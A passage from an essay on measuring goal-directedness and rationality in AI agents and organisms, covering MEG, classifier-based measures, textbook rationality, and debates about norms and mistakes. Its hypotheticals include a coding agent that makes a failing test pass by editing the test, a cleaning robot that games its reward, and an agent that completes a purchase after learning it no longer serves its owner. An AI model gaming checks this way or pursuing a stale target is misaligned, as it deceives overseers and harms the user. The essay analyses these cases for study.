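McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask whether a system behaves as if it were optimally pursuing some goal, given some set of beliefs. A "normative-epistemic" description attributes the goal and the beliefs together, as an imaginary environment with a success signal that the system can't see. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the best chance of at least one success in that environment, which needn't resemble the real one. Every system has a permissible description, though it may be trivial, such as an environment in which success is impossible. Every deterministic system also has an environment for which its behaviour is the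 only optimal one, because we can imagine an environment where any departure from that behaviour rules out any later success. A system that acts at random has no such environment, since a mixture of behaviours is optimal only if each one is optimal. McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They add that their framework can't yet rank permissible descriptions.

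John Wentworth, who gave the example of the jigsaw pieces, explains purpose by compression. He proposes that a thing is well modelled as optimised for an objective if a program of the form "find whatever scores highest on this objective, within these constraints" can generate it in far fewer bits than any other kind of program. For example, one could describe a network that plays Go by giving its layout and training objective instead of listing its weights, and then adding whatever is left over as noise. Petersen liked the proposal but objected that a rock also compresses well, given the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed, and nobody thinks a rock has a purpose. His doubt about whether being a product of optimisation amounts to being "supposed to" do something also seems justified here. The program for an ideal heart would need extra bits to describe a real heart that skips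 beats, but also to describe that heart's exact colour, and the number of bits doesn't show which difference is a defect.

### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing the goal. They argue that an unqualified definition based on optimal behaviour would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

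MEG doesn't have this consequence, because it gives the mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard admit this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could achieve there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The scores are indeed equal, but only because none of the behaviours provides any evidence of a goal. A bigger problem for MEG is that it may miss a goal, since a mouse that searches every corner for cheese may well want some and still scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that there is none.

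In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict on this mouse depends on how we set up the model, since its choices lead to different states, even if those states have the same utility. If utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, MEG is again 0, because every policy achieves the same utility and the only model policy is the random one. If utility can also depend on how soon the mouse falls in, its choices might affect utility and MEG could be positive. Both calculations are correct, because they define utility differently.

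Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell whether a system pursues the longer description or the shorter one. A researcher can separate any two candidates with a suitable experiment, such as offering the mouse a different piece of cheese, but there will always be more candidates. This problem also arises in practice, as in the CliffWorld results, where the search selected a goal region narrower than the real one.

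They also put a second mouse in the grid. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decisions, so what one should do depends on what the other will do. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The diagrams behind MEG represent a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically, so they don't fit this case. Models from game theory can handle it, but the researcher must assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

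This objection is more about what we can calculate than about what is objective. A researcher could hold the second mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the environment, and measure the first mouse in the usual way. But the result would hold only for that policy, and mice that adapt to each other won't keep their policies fixed for long.

### Looking for goals inside a network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare three ways a policy could be produced. The first is to choose every action at random, and the second is to choose a reward function at random and find a near-optimal policy for it. The third is like the second but uses a "sparse" reward function, which gives reward in only a few places, so doing well requires planning further ahead. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under a more purposeful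 method to its probability under a less purposeful one. To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives the more purposeful one a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The test used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies chosen to earn reward tended to keep moving and to pass through states with more ways out, which fits earlier work on why optimal policies often preserve options.

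For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with a training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on a set of mathematics problems. For some copies, the loss depended on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For others, training was sparse, meaning that the loss depended on a single token chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. On copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier gave the highest probability of sparse training when the loss had depended on one token per text, a lower probability when it had depended on ten, and the lowest when it had depended on all of them.

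This is good evidence that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace. The further claim that this trace is goal-directedness depends on the analogy between a sparse loss and a sparse reward. The labels came from the training method, not from observing that some copies pursued goals more than others. All the copies also learned from fixed texts that their outputs couldn't influence, and on Butlin's account such training doesn't give a system a goal.

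Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal can take very different forms in different systems, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. An astronaut may be flying to Venus but think she is going to the Evening Star, which is the same planet. If so, a complete record of what happens inside the mouse or the astronaut might not be enough to identify the goal.

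To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used another classifier, a "probe", to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network's weights.

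The experiment can't show much about agents. The networks only sort points, so even a successful probe would have identified a task that someone set, not an aim that guided a course of action. The failure also doesn't mean that the information was absent. A network's weights determine all its answers, so if the two tasks call for different answers, testing a network on a few points could reveal which task it had learned. The probe may have failed because many sets of weights can produce the same function. In a network with hidden units, for example, swapping two of them along with their connections rearranges the weights but leaves every answer unchanged. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of probe may explain the failure. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations, so its success is compatible with this failure.

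Intervening on a network could provide stronger evidence about its goals than reading its state. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for ICLR 2026, proposes such tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. A thermostat stores something like a goal, since turning its dial changes the temperature it brings about, but it doesn't stabilise that goal, since nothing in it turns the dial back if someone knocks it. If a researcher changes a suspected goal inside a coding agent and the agent then works towards something else, she has stronger evidence than a correlation could provide. She still has to decide what the altered state represented and which changes in behaviour count as working towards something.

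### What the researcher supplies

All five proposals require the researcher to supply something before the calculation can begin.

| Proposal | What the researcher supplies | What the calculation gives |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | The decisions and options, the target or candidate utility functions, and the maximum-entropy model of choice | How much better the best candidate predicts the behaviour than chance does |
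| Orseau and colleagues | The goals, the reactions a device can have, the model of an agent's errors, and the starting probabilities | The probability that the system is an agent |
| McGregor and colleagues | The possible inputs and actions, and the rule that an agent maximises its chance of at least one success | Which combinations of goals and beliefs are permissible |
| John Wentworth | A programming language and background knowledge | How many bits an optimising program saves, at least in principle |
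| Xu and Rivera | The methods for generating policies, or the kinds of training that stand in for them | Which method or kind of training probably produced the system |

*Agents and Devices* is the most explicit about this dependence, since it presents its result as a subjective probability. Other measures need further inputs. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, needs an estimate of an agent's abilities, because it compares the agent's performance with what those abilities would allow. A clumsy agent that does its best can therefore still get the top score.

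Defenders of the measures can accept all this. To the worry that attributing a goal is only interpretation, *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. A passenger on a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and at zero relative to her seat. Somebody has to choose the reference point, but her speed relative to it is a matter of fact. Similarly, once reaching the cheese is chosen as the candidate objective, it is an objective fact that this objective doesn't help anyone predict a mouse that always turns right.

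Rajcic and Søgaard would agree with much of this. They hold that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to observe it, but they don't consider the measures misguided. Their conclusion rules out a single number for how goal-directed a system is in itself, but it doesn't count against an objective measure of fit. In practice, a researcher who chooses the target after seeing the behaviour can still obtain almost any score. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the candidate targets in advance and testing their predictions in new situations.

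MEG doesn't include such a test. It measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations where the researcher applies it. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end would have had similar scores. Only moving the coin could separate them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant and can design the environments, and if the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. It describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

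### Which moves were mistakes?

The coding agent shows how much MEG depends on the target. Suppose the agent can edit the failing test, repair the program, or ask for help. Editing and repairing both make the test pass, but only repairing makes the program calculate the right tax. The table gives the signed version of MEG for three agents, each of which always chooses one particular option.

| What the agent always does | Target: the test passes | Target: the tax is right |
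|---|---|---|
| Edits the test | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Repairs the program | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Asks for help | −1.10 | −0.41 |

An agent that cared only about the test passing would be as likely to edit the test as to repair the program. The best model therefore gives each action a probability of ½, compared with ⅓ by chance, and the score is ln ½ − ln ⅓ = 0.41. On this target, the agent that cheats by editing the test is as goal-directed as the one that repairs the program. The agent that asks for help takes the only action that leaves the test failing, so it gets the lowest possible score, as if it wanted the test to fail. If the target were that nobody tampers with the test, asking for help and repairing the program would both score 0.41, and editing the test would score −1.10. A programmer would have several reasons to prefer one of these targets, but the formula provides none.

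Even with the target fixed, MEG doesn't determine which actions were mistakes, because Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image explanations get the same score. The 80% mouse's score of 0.19 fits either a mouse that wants cheese and goes the wrong way one time in five, or one that wants to avoid cheese and goes the wrong way four times in five. The signed version favours the first description because it counts doing better than chance as success. That rule is sensible, but it comes from the researcher's idea of what trying to get something is like, not from the mouse's behaviour.

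## By which standard is an AI agent rational or irrational?

AI textbooks define a rational agent by a target that somebody else supplies, much as researchers supply the target when they measure goal-directedness. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea that a rational agent does the right thing. To a first approximation, they say, the right action is whichever one will make the agent most successful. A "performance measure" sets the criteria for success. In the full definition, a rational agent chooses the action that maximises its expected score on this measure, given what it has observed and already knows:

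rational action = the action a that maximises Σ P(o | e, a) × M(o)

Here e is the agent's evidence, P(o | e, a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and M(o) is the score for that outcome. Universities still teach this. The lecture slides *Intelligent Agents and Environments*, which follow the same textbook, present AI as the pursuit of rational action. According to the course notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, machines have no preferences of their own, so M is at first in the mind of the designer or the users.

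Suppose a shop owner plans to sell umbrellas at an outdoor fair on Saturday. She tells an AI agent to have 200 delivered by Friday, as cheaply as it can, and scores it 2,000 points for delivery on time, minus a point for every pound it spends. Supplier A charges £900 and has a 95% chance of delivering on time. Supplier B charges £700 but has a 60% chance. While comparing them, the agent reads an email in the owner's inbox, which she hasn't seen yet, saying that the organisers have cancelled the fair. The agent orders from A.

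| Option | Assigned measure, before and after the email | Owner's expected profit before the email | Owner's expected profit after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from A | 1,000 | £1,000 | −£900 |
| Buy from B | 500 | £500 | −£700 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | £0 | £0 |

The profit columns assume that the umbrellas would have sold for £2,000 at the fair and that she can't sell them anywhere else. Until the email arrived, each option had the same value on both measures. Afterwards, buying from A was still the rational choice on the assigned measure but the worst choice on the owner's profit. The definition doesn't favour either measure, because it concerns how well the agent's means fit an end, whatever that end is.

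Designers can reduce the problem by measuring what they want to achieve. A cleaning robot that earns points for the dirt it picks up could tip the dirt out and collect it again. A robot that earns points for a clean floor has less reason to misbehave. But this advice concerns the choice of measure, and the dirt-tipping robot still meets the definition of a rational agent.

Kibble, in *Communication Breakdown?*, calls this conception of rationality instrumental. He also reports the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's view that a theory of rationality should guide action, assess it, and explain or predict it. Bermúdez argues that decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice, can't do all three. The textbook definition is a good guide for a designer who already has a measure, but it is more controversial as a standard for assessing what the agent did.

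### Should a rational agent question its target?

Stuart Russell, one of the textbook's two authors, now criticises the practice of giving machines fixed objectives, which he calls the "standard model". People rarely state an objective without leaving something out, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell proposes machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine always has some incentive to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

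Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think this is an improvement but that Russell should have gone further, because what people want isn't always worth having. In their view, a machine that finds sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. A rational machine would also respond to normative reasons, meaning considerations for or against adopting an end. They think this would explain why a machine should be uncertain about people's ends, a requirement that seems to them ad hoc in Russell's account. They don't ask for machines with the kind of freedom Kant thought morality requires, and they doubt machines will ever have it.

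They accuse AI researchers of "objectionably reductive analyses of normative concepts". An engineer could reply that a performance measure is a measurable substitute for good performance, not an analysis of anything, and that "rational" is a technical term for scoring well on that measure. This defence is fair unless the engineer then concludes that a high-scoring agent did what it should have done, because that conclusion uses the ordinary concept of rationality rather than the technical one.

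Engineers who accept Wright and Sparks's aim would still need a way to tell which ends are good, and people disagree about that far more than about which supplier is cheaper. An agent that acts on its own view of what is worthwhile might also refuse a harmless request because it seems pointless.

### Human reasoning as the benchmark

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, also think that there is more to rationality than maximising utility. They argue, among other things, that defining it this way would merge rationality with ethics, since nobody could then act rationally but unethically. This doesn't follow from the textbook definition, which allows any measure. A program that maximises the number of people who fall for its fraudulent emails is rational by that definition but unethical. They are more convincing when they borrow the economist Tyler Cowen's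 distinction between instrumental rationality, procedural rationality (whether someone forms their values in a sensible way) and expressive rationality (whether they have the right values). The textbook definition covers only the instrumental kind.

Besold and Uckelman's main claim is that the standard of rationality for machines comes from how people actually reason. Psychologists compare people's reasoning with the rules of logic and probability, and people often fall short. In a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, many people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Besold and Uckelman argue that a machine with human-like intelligence would have to share such failings, because people need to understand the machines they work with and might find a perfect reasoner eerie. People therefore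 want machines to reason as people do, even when people reason badly. "Rational" is a normative word for both people and machines, but the norm for a machine is a description of human reasoning.

This standard suits a conversation partner better than a purchasing agent. Besold and Uckelman exclude pocket calculators, since nobody cares how a calculator reaches the right answer, and the shop owner might feel the same about an agent that compares prices. They also acknowledge that the evidence for the eeriness effect is inconsistent. Even if they are right, they haven't reduced the norm to a description of how people reason. A machine that reasons differently is at fault only because people want one they can understand.

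*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what communities approve and punish. It models a person as something like a language model, which acts by completing patterns learned from its culture. Most of the time, people in effect ask what someone like them does in a situation like this. People also learn to list their options, predict the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value, and some communities enforce this procedure. A journal will reject an economist's paper if it violates the axioms of expected utility theory, and a manager who can't defend a decision with a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

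On this theory, a system can pursue a goal without maximising anything. If its context includes the goal of maximising quarterly profits, it will continue with the kind of action one would expect from reading business texts. The theory is about people, but it extends easily to language models because the idea came from them.

It also comes close to a reduction. Leibo and colleagues count a thought or action as rational if it is a probable completion of a context that includes the relevant observations and the community's active norms of reasoning, and they explain norms by conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. One of their own examples raises a difficulty. A supporter of gun control looks at a table of crime figures in which the raw numbers suggest that a ban worked, but the ratios show the opposite. He knows he should calculate the ratios, does so, dislikes the answer and finds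 an excuse to ignore it. Given his political identity, that was a probable completion, and his friends may well approve of it. To call it irrational, we have to say that the rule about ratios counts as a norm of reasoning here and loyalty to his side doesn't. The obvious reason to say so is that ratios are a better guide to whether the ban worked, which would be true whatever his community rewarded.

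### When is the standard the agent's own?

A community can hold an agent to a standard that the agent itself is not committed to. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to give criteria for when a system is itself committed to a norm, which an experimenter can check without knowing what the system believes or wants.

The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami argues that a commitment isn't a disposition. Someone can be committed to doing more about climate change while doing too little, and someone may be likely to become addicted to social media without being committed to using it. A committed person is ready to accept criticism for falling short and to try to do better.

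To find an observable counterpart, Fleig-Goldstein defines rationality as a relation between a strategy, a goal, an environment and a set of constraints. The experimenter stipulates the goal. Constraints are facts about the system that impede its performance, such as a limited memory or a misleading sentence in its context. A system is "resource-rational" if it does as well as any system could under the same constraints. The experimenter then changes a constraint and observes whether the system adapts its strategy. For instance, an agent with an hour might reasonably read all fifty suppliers' price lists in alphabetical order. If it has only a minute, it should start with the suppliers most likely to be cheap and reliable. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability to stay resource-rational as constraints change a "meta-reflective capacity", and argues that a system is committed to a goal if and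 only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal.

Commitments come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when nothing else is available, while another would rather starve. One person's commitment is stronger than another's if every constraint that defeats it also defeats the other's, and some constraints defeat only the other's. This rule doesn't rank two people who give way under different pressures, such as hunger and embarrassment. Fleig-Goldstein sees signs of a limited commitment to the norms of arithmetic in OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When told that 3 + 3 is 7, it insisted on 6, whereas its predecessor GPT-3 would often agree and apologise.

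According to Fleig-Goldstein, observing this capacity logically entails a limited commitment, rather than just providing evidence of one. This is true only if the capacity is sufficient for such a commitment, which is a philosophical claim that no experiment on an agent can establish. He accepts that a stream might count as weakly committed to flowing downhill, since it finds a way around obstacles. But a stream that stops at a dam hasn't made a mistake. If a commitment consists only of persistence and flexibility, it is unclear why failing to fulfill it should be an error, for a stream or for an agent.

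### The agent that bought the umbrellas

None of these papers discusses an agent that keeps pursuing a target after learning that the target no longer serves the person who set it, but their arguments have implications for the umbrella agent.

| Position | Was it irrational to buy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Besold and Uckelman | Probably | Most people in its place would have stopped or asked the owner |
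| Wright and Sparks | Yes | There was no good reason left to buy the umbrellas |
| Leibo and colleagues | It depends on the community | Some workplaces expect a buyer to check with the owner, and others expect a buyer to carry out the order |
| Fleig-Goldstein | It depends on the stipulated goal | The agent did well at meeting its target and badly at serving the owner |

Only Wright and Sparks's view makes the purchase irrational regardless of what people usually do or which goal an experimenter stipulates. Besold and Uckelman's verdict could change with evidence about how people behave. Employees sometimes carry out orders that have lost their purpose, and if most people did so, an agent that did the same would be reasoning as people do.

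Russell's uncertain machine would also avoid the mistake, because the email is strong evidence that the owner no longer wants umbrellas. His view differs from Wright and Sparks's if she reads the email and still tells the agent to buy the umbrellas and leave them in a field to rot. Once Russell's machine is sure that she means it, it has learned what she wants and buys them. Wright and Sparks would expect a rational agent to recognise that the end is pointless, although her right to waste her own money might still be a reason to comply.

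On Fleig-Goldstein's account, it matters why the agent carried on. Language models often have trouble using information from the middle of a long text, so the agent may have read the email and then lost track of it. If it cancels the order as soon as someone reminds it of the email, its memory failed. If it can repeat what the email said and still places the order, it has at best a weak commitment to the owner's interests.

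### Incoherence, poor means and ignored reasons

Someone who calls an agent irrational may mean that its choices are incoherent, that it chose poor means to its end, or that it failed to respond to a reason. The umbrella agent's choices were coherent, and it picked the best supplier for its assigned target. It can therefore be called irrational only in the third sense, for ignoring a reason to stop.

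An agent with incoherent preferences could fall for a money pump, paying each time it switched suppliers until it was back with supplier A. An evaluator can find this in the log without any view on what the agent should buy, but she must assume that the options stayed the same, since returning to A makes sense if A has cut its price. Passing this test shows very little, because an agent with a steady preference for useless umbrellas would pass too. Besold and Uckelman object to economists' definitions of rationality on the grounds that consistent preferences are only a small part of what people mean by the word.

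To show that an agent chose poor means, an evaluator needs a target, the agent's information and its options, and must decide how much calculation to expect. Russell distinguishes perfect rationality, which is doing whatever would be most successful given the information, from bounded optimality, which also allows for limited computing resources. Suppose the agent has fifty price lists but time to read only twenty, and misses the cheapest. It falls short of perfect rationality but may still be as good as any program could be in the time. After choosing between these standards, the evaluator only has to compare and calculate. She needn't check whether the agent calculated anything itself. Leibo and colleagues, for example, describe Hadza bow makers in Tanzania who produce very effective bows by following tradition, although they don't know about some of the design trade-offs.

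Evaluators can therefore check for incoherence and for poor means without taking a view on what the agent has reason to do, provided that they state their assumptions about the options and the target. They can't check whether the agent ignored a reason without taking such a view. They could run the umbrella task many times with different emails, saying that the organisers have cancelled the fair, that they have moved it to another field, or that the caterer has cancelled. If the agent stops only when there is no fair, its behaviour depends on whether the fair is happening and not on the word "cancelled". The experiment shows which information changes the agent's behaviour, but evaluators who call that behaviour correct are assuming that the loss of the fair is a reason to stop and the loss of the caterer isn't.

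The email is clearly a reason for the owner to cancel the order, but it is also disputable whether it is a reason for the agent. Kibble cites Donald Davidson's remark that autonomous drones attack a target because the people who design and operate them want it attacked, not because the drones do. If the umbrella agent has no desires of its own either, someone who thinks that all reasons depend on desires will say that the email gave the agent no reason to do anything, and that its design is at fault. Wright and Sparks need to reject this view if they want to call the agent itself irrational.

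An evaluator can often avoid the dispute by restating the target. If the task was to buy umbrellas to sell at Saturday's fair, then buying them after the fair was cancelled was a poor means to that end, which anyone can check. But the owner's instruction mentioned only 200 umbrellas, Friday and the price, so an evaluator who restates it this way has already decided that her purpose matters more than her words.

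## Can normative concepts be left unreduced and still explain behaviour?

No entry in the umbrella agent's log could show whether its owner's purpose mattered more than her words. Some philosophers think that using words such as "reason", "mistake" and "goal" always requires this kind of judgement, so no description can replace them. Even if these philosophers are right, they still have to show how such words can explain the behaviour of a person, a hen or a program.

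### Davidson on belief and physics

Donald Davidson's argument, in his essay *Mental Events* (1970), has three premises.

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are effects of them. A woman's decision to leave makes her feet move.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict law connects events under their mental descriptions with events under their physical descriptions.

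The decision must therefore also have a physical description, since a strict law could not cover it otherwise. Davidson concluded that every mental event of this kind is a physical event, although no law lets anyone translate between the mental and physical descriptions.

The third premise needs the most defence. To work out what someone believes, we have to fit each belief together with everything else the person believes, wants and does. Suppose neuroscientists find that a pattern of brain activity has always accompanied the belief that it is raining. They then find the pattern in a man who is hanging out his washing and says the sky is clear. If the correlation were a strict law, he would believe it was raining whatever else he said or did. But it would be more sensible to conclude that the pattern doesn't always go with that belief. An ideal of rationality governs how we use the word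 "belief", and Davidson held that nothing in physical theory corresponds to that ideal.

Critics such as Jerry Fodor pointed out that geology has no strict laws either. But a geologist who finds an exception looks for a further physical cause, such as a harder layer of rock, whereas the neuroscientists gave up their correlation because of what it made sense for a man with wet washing to believe. Davidson's argument also allows for rough generalisations. If researchers find a pattern in a network that usually appears when an agent has noticed a prohibition, they can use it as evidence that the agent has noticed one, though the agent's other words and actions may outweigh that evidence.

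Davidson thought that reasons explain actions by causing them. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he observed that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the test that the coding agent edited had been wrong, and the agent had worked this out. It would have had a good reason to edit the test, but it might still have edited it only to get a passing result. On Davidson's view, the reason that explains the edit is the one that caused it.

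### Sellars and Brandom on commitments

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. He denied that this describes the state. Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a person says it, but the person is also committed to the thing being coloured, can't consistently add that it is green all over, and may have to explain how she knows. Brandom thinks people in conversation keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say.

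Brandom, like Bilgrami, holds that commitments aren't dispositions. Someone who says that a price is £100 and the tax is 8% is committed to a total of £108, even if she always answers £107. Brandom argues that we can't explain her commitments just by how her community treats her, the way Leibo and colleagues explain norms by patterns of approval and disapproval. A community can punish the wrong person, so we would also need to know which punishments are correct. He accepts that his explanation contains norms "all the way down".

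Brandom's account explains norms by more norms, as critics complain. That would be a failure if he were offering a reduction, but talk of commitments can explain some behaviour without one. For example, a programmer releases her software because a coding agent reported that all tests pass, and she took the report as entitling her to rely on the program. Describing the report only as a string of characters would leave out why she acted on it.

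### Hens and golf balls

Davidson and Brandom wrote mainly about creatures that can talk, but Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Biological mistakes*, find standards of correctness throughout the living world. A broody hen makes a mistake when it tries to hatch a golf ball, whereas electrons and the other things physics studies do not make mistakes.

A mistake has to be something the organism does, so the dinosaurs made no mistake when a meteorite wiped them out. A mistake also differs from a malfunction. A hen that sits on a golf ball is doing the wrong thing, but it isn't malfunctioning, because even healthy hens can't make fine enough distinctions to sit only on eggs.

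The paper defines a mistake as an action that threatens the correct function of the system performing it, of one of that system's parts, or of a larger whole to which the system belongs. An action threatens a function if it causes a state inconsistent with that function, or would cause one if nothing broke the causal link. Whether an action is a mistake depends on the environment, just as driving on the left is a mistake in the United States but not in Britain. It doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a hen that sits on a golf ball is making a mistake even when farmers exploit this behaviour to manage their hens.

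The definition uses the phrase "correct function" without saying what makes a function correct. Oderberg and colleagues say it is compatible with several theories, including the selected-effects theory. A reductionist could therefore accept the definition and say that the hen's behaviour is a mistake because of what natural selection favoured brooding for. The paper is "non-reductionist in spirit and letter", but Oderberg and colleagues acknowledge that the framework alone doesn't prove mistakes are irreducible.

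The philosopher John Haugeland argued that biology gives no grounds for saying that a properly working animal has made a mistake. He imagined a bird species that had evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most were poisonous. If a healthy bird rejected a rare harmless one, he saw no basis for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, replies that the bird's response serves the task of finding safe food, and that it can fail at this task even when nothing in the bird is broken. She calls this "mindless misrepresentation".

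Toribio thinks biological theories can't explain culpable error. Her example is a logician who has learned that London is larger than Paris and Paris is larger than St Louis, but says that St Louis is larger than London. We can ask him for his reasons, and he should have known better. Brandom's account describes this kind of error. So even if mistake theory is right about hens, it doesn't follow that a hen or a program can be at fault in the way the logician is.

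### What starts a clot and what ends a meal

The best way to test whether an unreduced norm can be useful to science is to see what biologists can do with it. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) start from the requirement that an action should happen when, and only when, an organism needs it, and then ask how the organism manages this.

Blood should clot when a vessel is injured, but platelets, the cells that begin a clot, have no receptor for injuries. Their GPVI receptor responds to GPO, a sequence of three amino acids. This sequence occurs repeatedly in collagen, a protein that platelets reliably come into contact with when something damages the vessel wall. Platelets can respond quickly because the sequence is simple and always the same, whereas injuries vary enormously.

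Eating poses the opposite problem of when to stop. The goal is to supply the tissues with nutrients, but these commonly take several hours to arrive, so an animal that ate until they did would eat far too much. Animals stop in response to earlier signals, including hormones and the stretching of the stomach.

Hill and colleagues call the amino-acid sequence and the stretched stomach "markers". Their formal definition says that x is a marker for y, for a given organism, goal and environment, if it meets four conditions:

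1. The organism's behaviour towards y is directed at the goal.
2. x and y are different things.
3. x is either a feature of y or something separate that is systematically associated with it.
4. The organism could use x to achieve the goal.

Because organisms respond to markers, they can make mistakes while working normally. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the GPO sequence without any injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Other species can also exploit markers. The worm *C. elegans* finds the bacteria it eats by smell, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. After being infected, worms can learn to avoid the smell, which changes their response to the marker even though the bacteria stay the same.

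The definition covers only organisms and their parts, but in CoinRun the end of the level similarly served as a sign of the coin.

### Four versions of a trigger

Hill and colleagues use markers to argue that a physical description leaves something out. They call the GPO sequence M1 and imagine three variants of it.

| Marker | Physical difference from M1 | Effect on clotting | Response to it |
|---|---|---|---|
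| M1 | None | Starts reliably and in time | Correct |
| M2 | May be large | Starts as reliably as with M1 | Correct |
| M3 | May be small | Starts less reliably or too late | Mistaken |
| M4 | May be small | Starts sooner than with M1 | Correct, with an added advantage |

A chemist who sorted the four molecules by structure might put M3 and M4 with M1 and leave M2 out. To group M2 with M1 and keep M3 separate, we need to know what clotting is supposed to achieve. The right grouping can also change while the molecules stay the same. If conditions made dangerous clots more likely, responding to M3 could become correct.

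The example shows that the structure of the molecules doesn't determine which responses are correct, but another description still could. A reductionist can describe the effects of each marker as well as its structure, and say that animals with M3 are more likely to bleed to death in one environment and more likely to survive in another. That description would produce the right groups. Someone who thinks it still leaves out the correctness of the response needs a further argument, since a reductionist will say that correctness here just is a contribution to survival.

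### Hypotheses about blood

Oderberg and colleagues propose several experiments based on the idea of a mistake. They ask whether proteins that resemble collagen could cause platelets to start an unnecessary clot by mistake. If so, the GPVI receptor should bind to these proteins, which a laboratory can test. They also ask how platelets time the start and end of clotting and determine that a clot is big enough. They doubt that clotting stops at any particular size or mass, because a clot only has to be sufficient for the animal's health and survival. They therefore expect that a good model of clotting will have to include its goal from the outset.

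Other proposals concern memory and learning. *C. elegans* can remember the temperature at which it was fed, and will look for food at that temperature for several hours. The paper asks whether the worm can misidentify or misremember the temperature. In zebra finches, the male brings most of the nest material and the female rearranges it. Hill and colleagues also predict that she will correct his work by a standard for a good nest, because she can't wait to see whether the chicks survive.

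Earlier research on birdsong provides some support for internal standards. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating their fathers and practise thousands of times. In recordings, their dopamine neurons, which are involved in reward, were more active when an attempt came closer to the father's song. The birds seem to compare their performance with a target, even when no food or other external reward follows.

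These are mostly proposals, since neither paper reports an experiment of its own. They show that an unreduced norm can lead to hypotheses. The questions about timing, for example, come from asking how clotting could go wrong. But researchers can run the experiments without using the norm. A chemist can find out whether GPVI binds to a certain protein without deciding whether the resulting clot would be a mistake. Oderberg and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist might arrive at the same hypotheses without thinking about mistakes. They claim that stating the idea openly makes such hypotheses easier to find, which is a claim about good research practice and doesn't depend on whether the norm is irreducible.

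### A dog at a closed door

Tugby argues more directly against reduction, mainly by criticising Nagel's account of goal-directedness as flexible and persistent behaviour. Systems often fail to reach their goals, and if an outcome never occurs, it is unclear on this account what makes it the goal. A homing missile may miss because its target released a decoy, and scientists may search for an element that doesn't exist. Tugby also describes his baby son crying at night while his parents slept. The boy may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying alone doesn't determine which.

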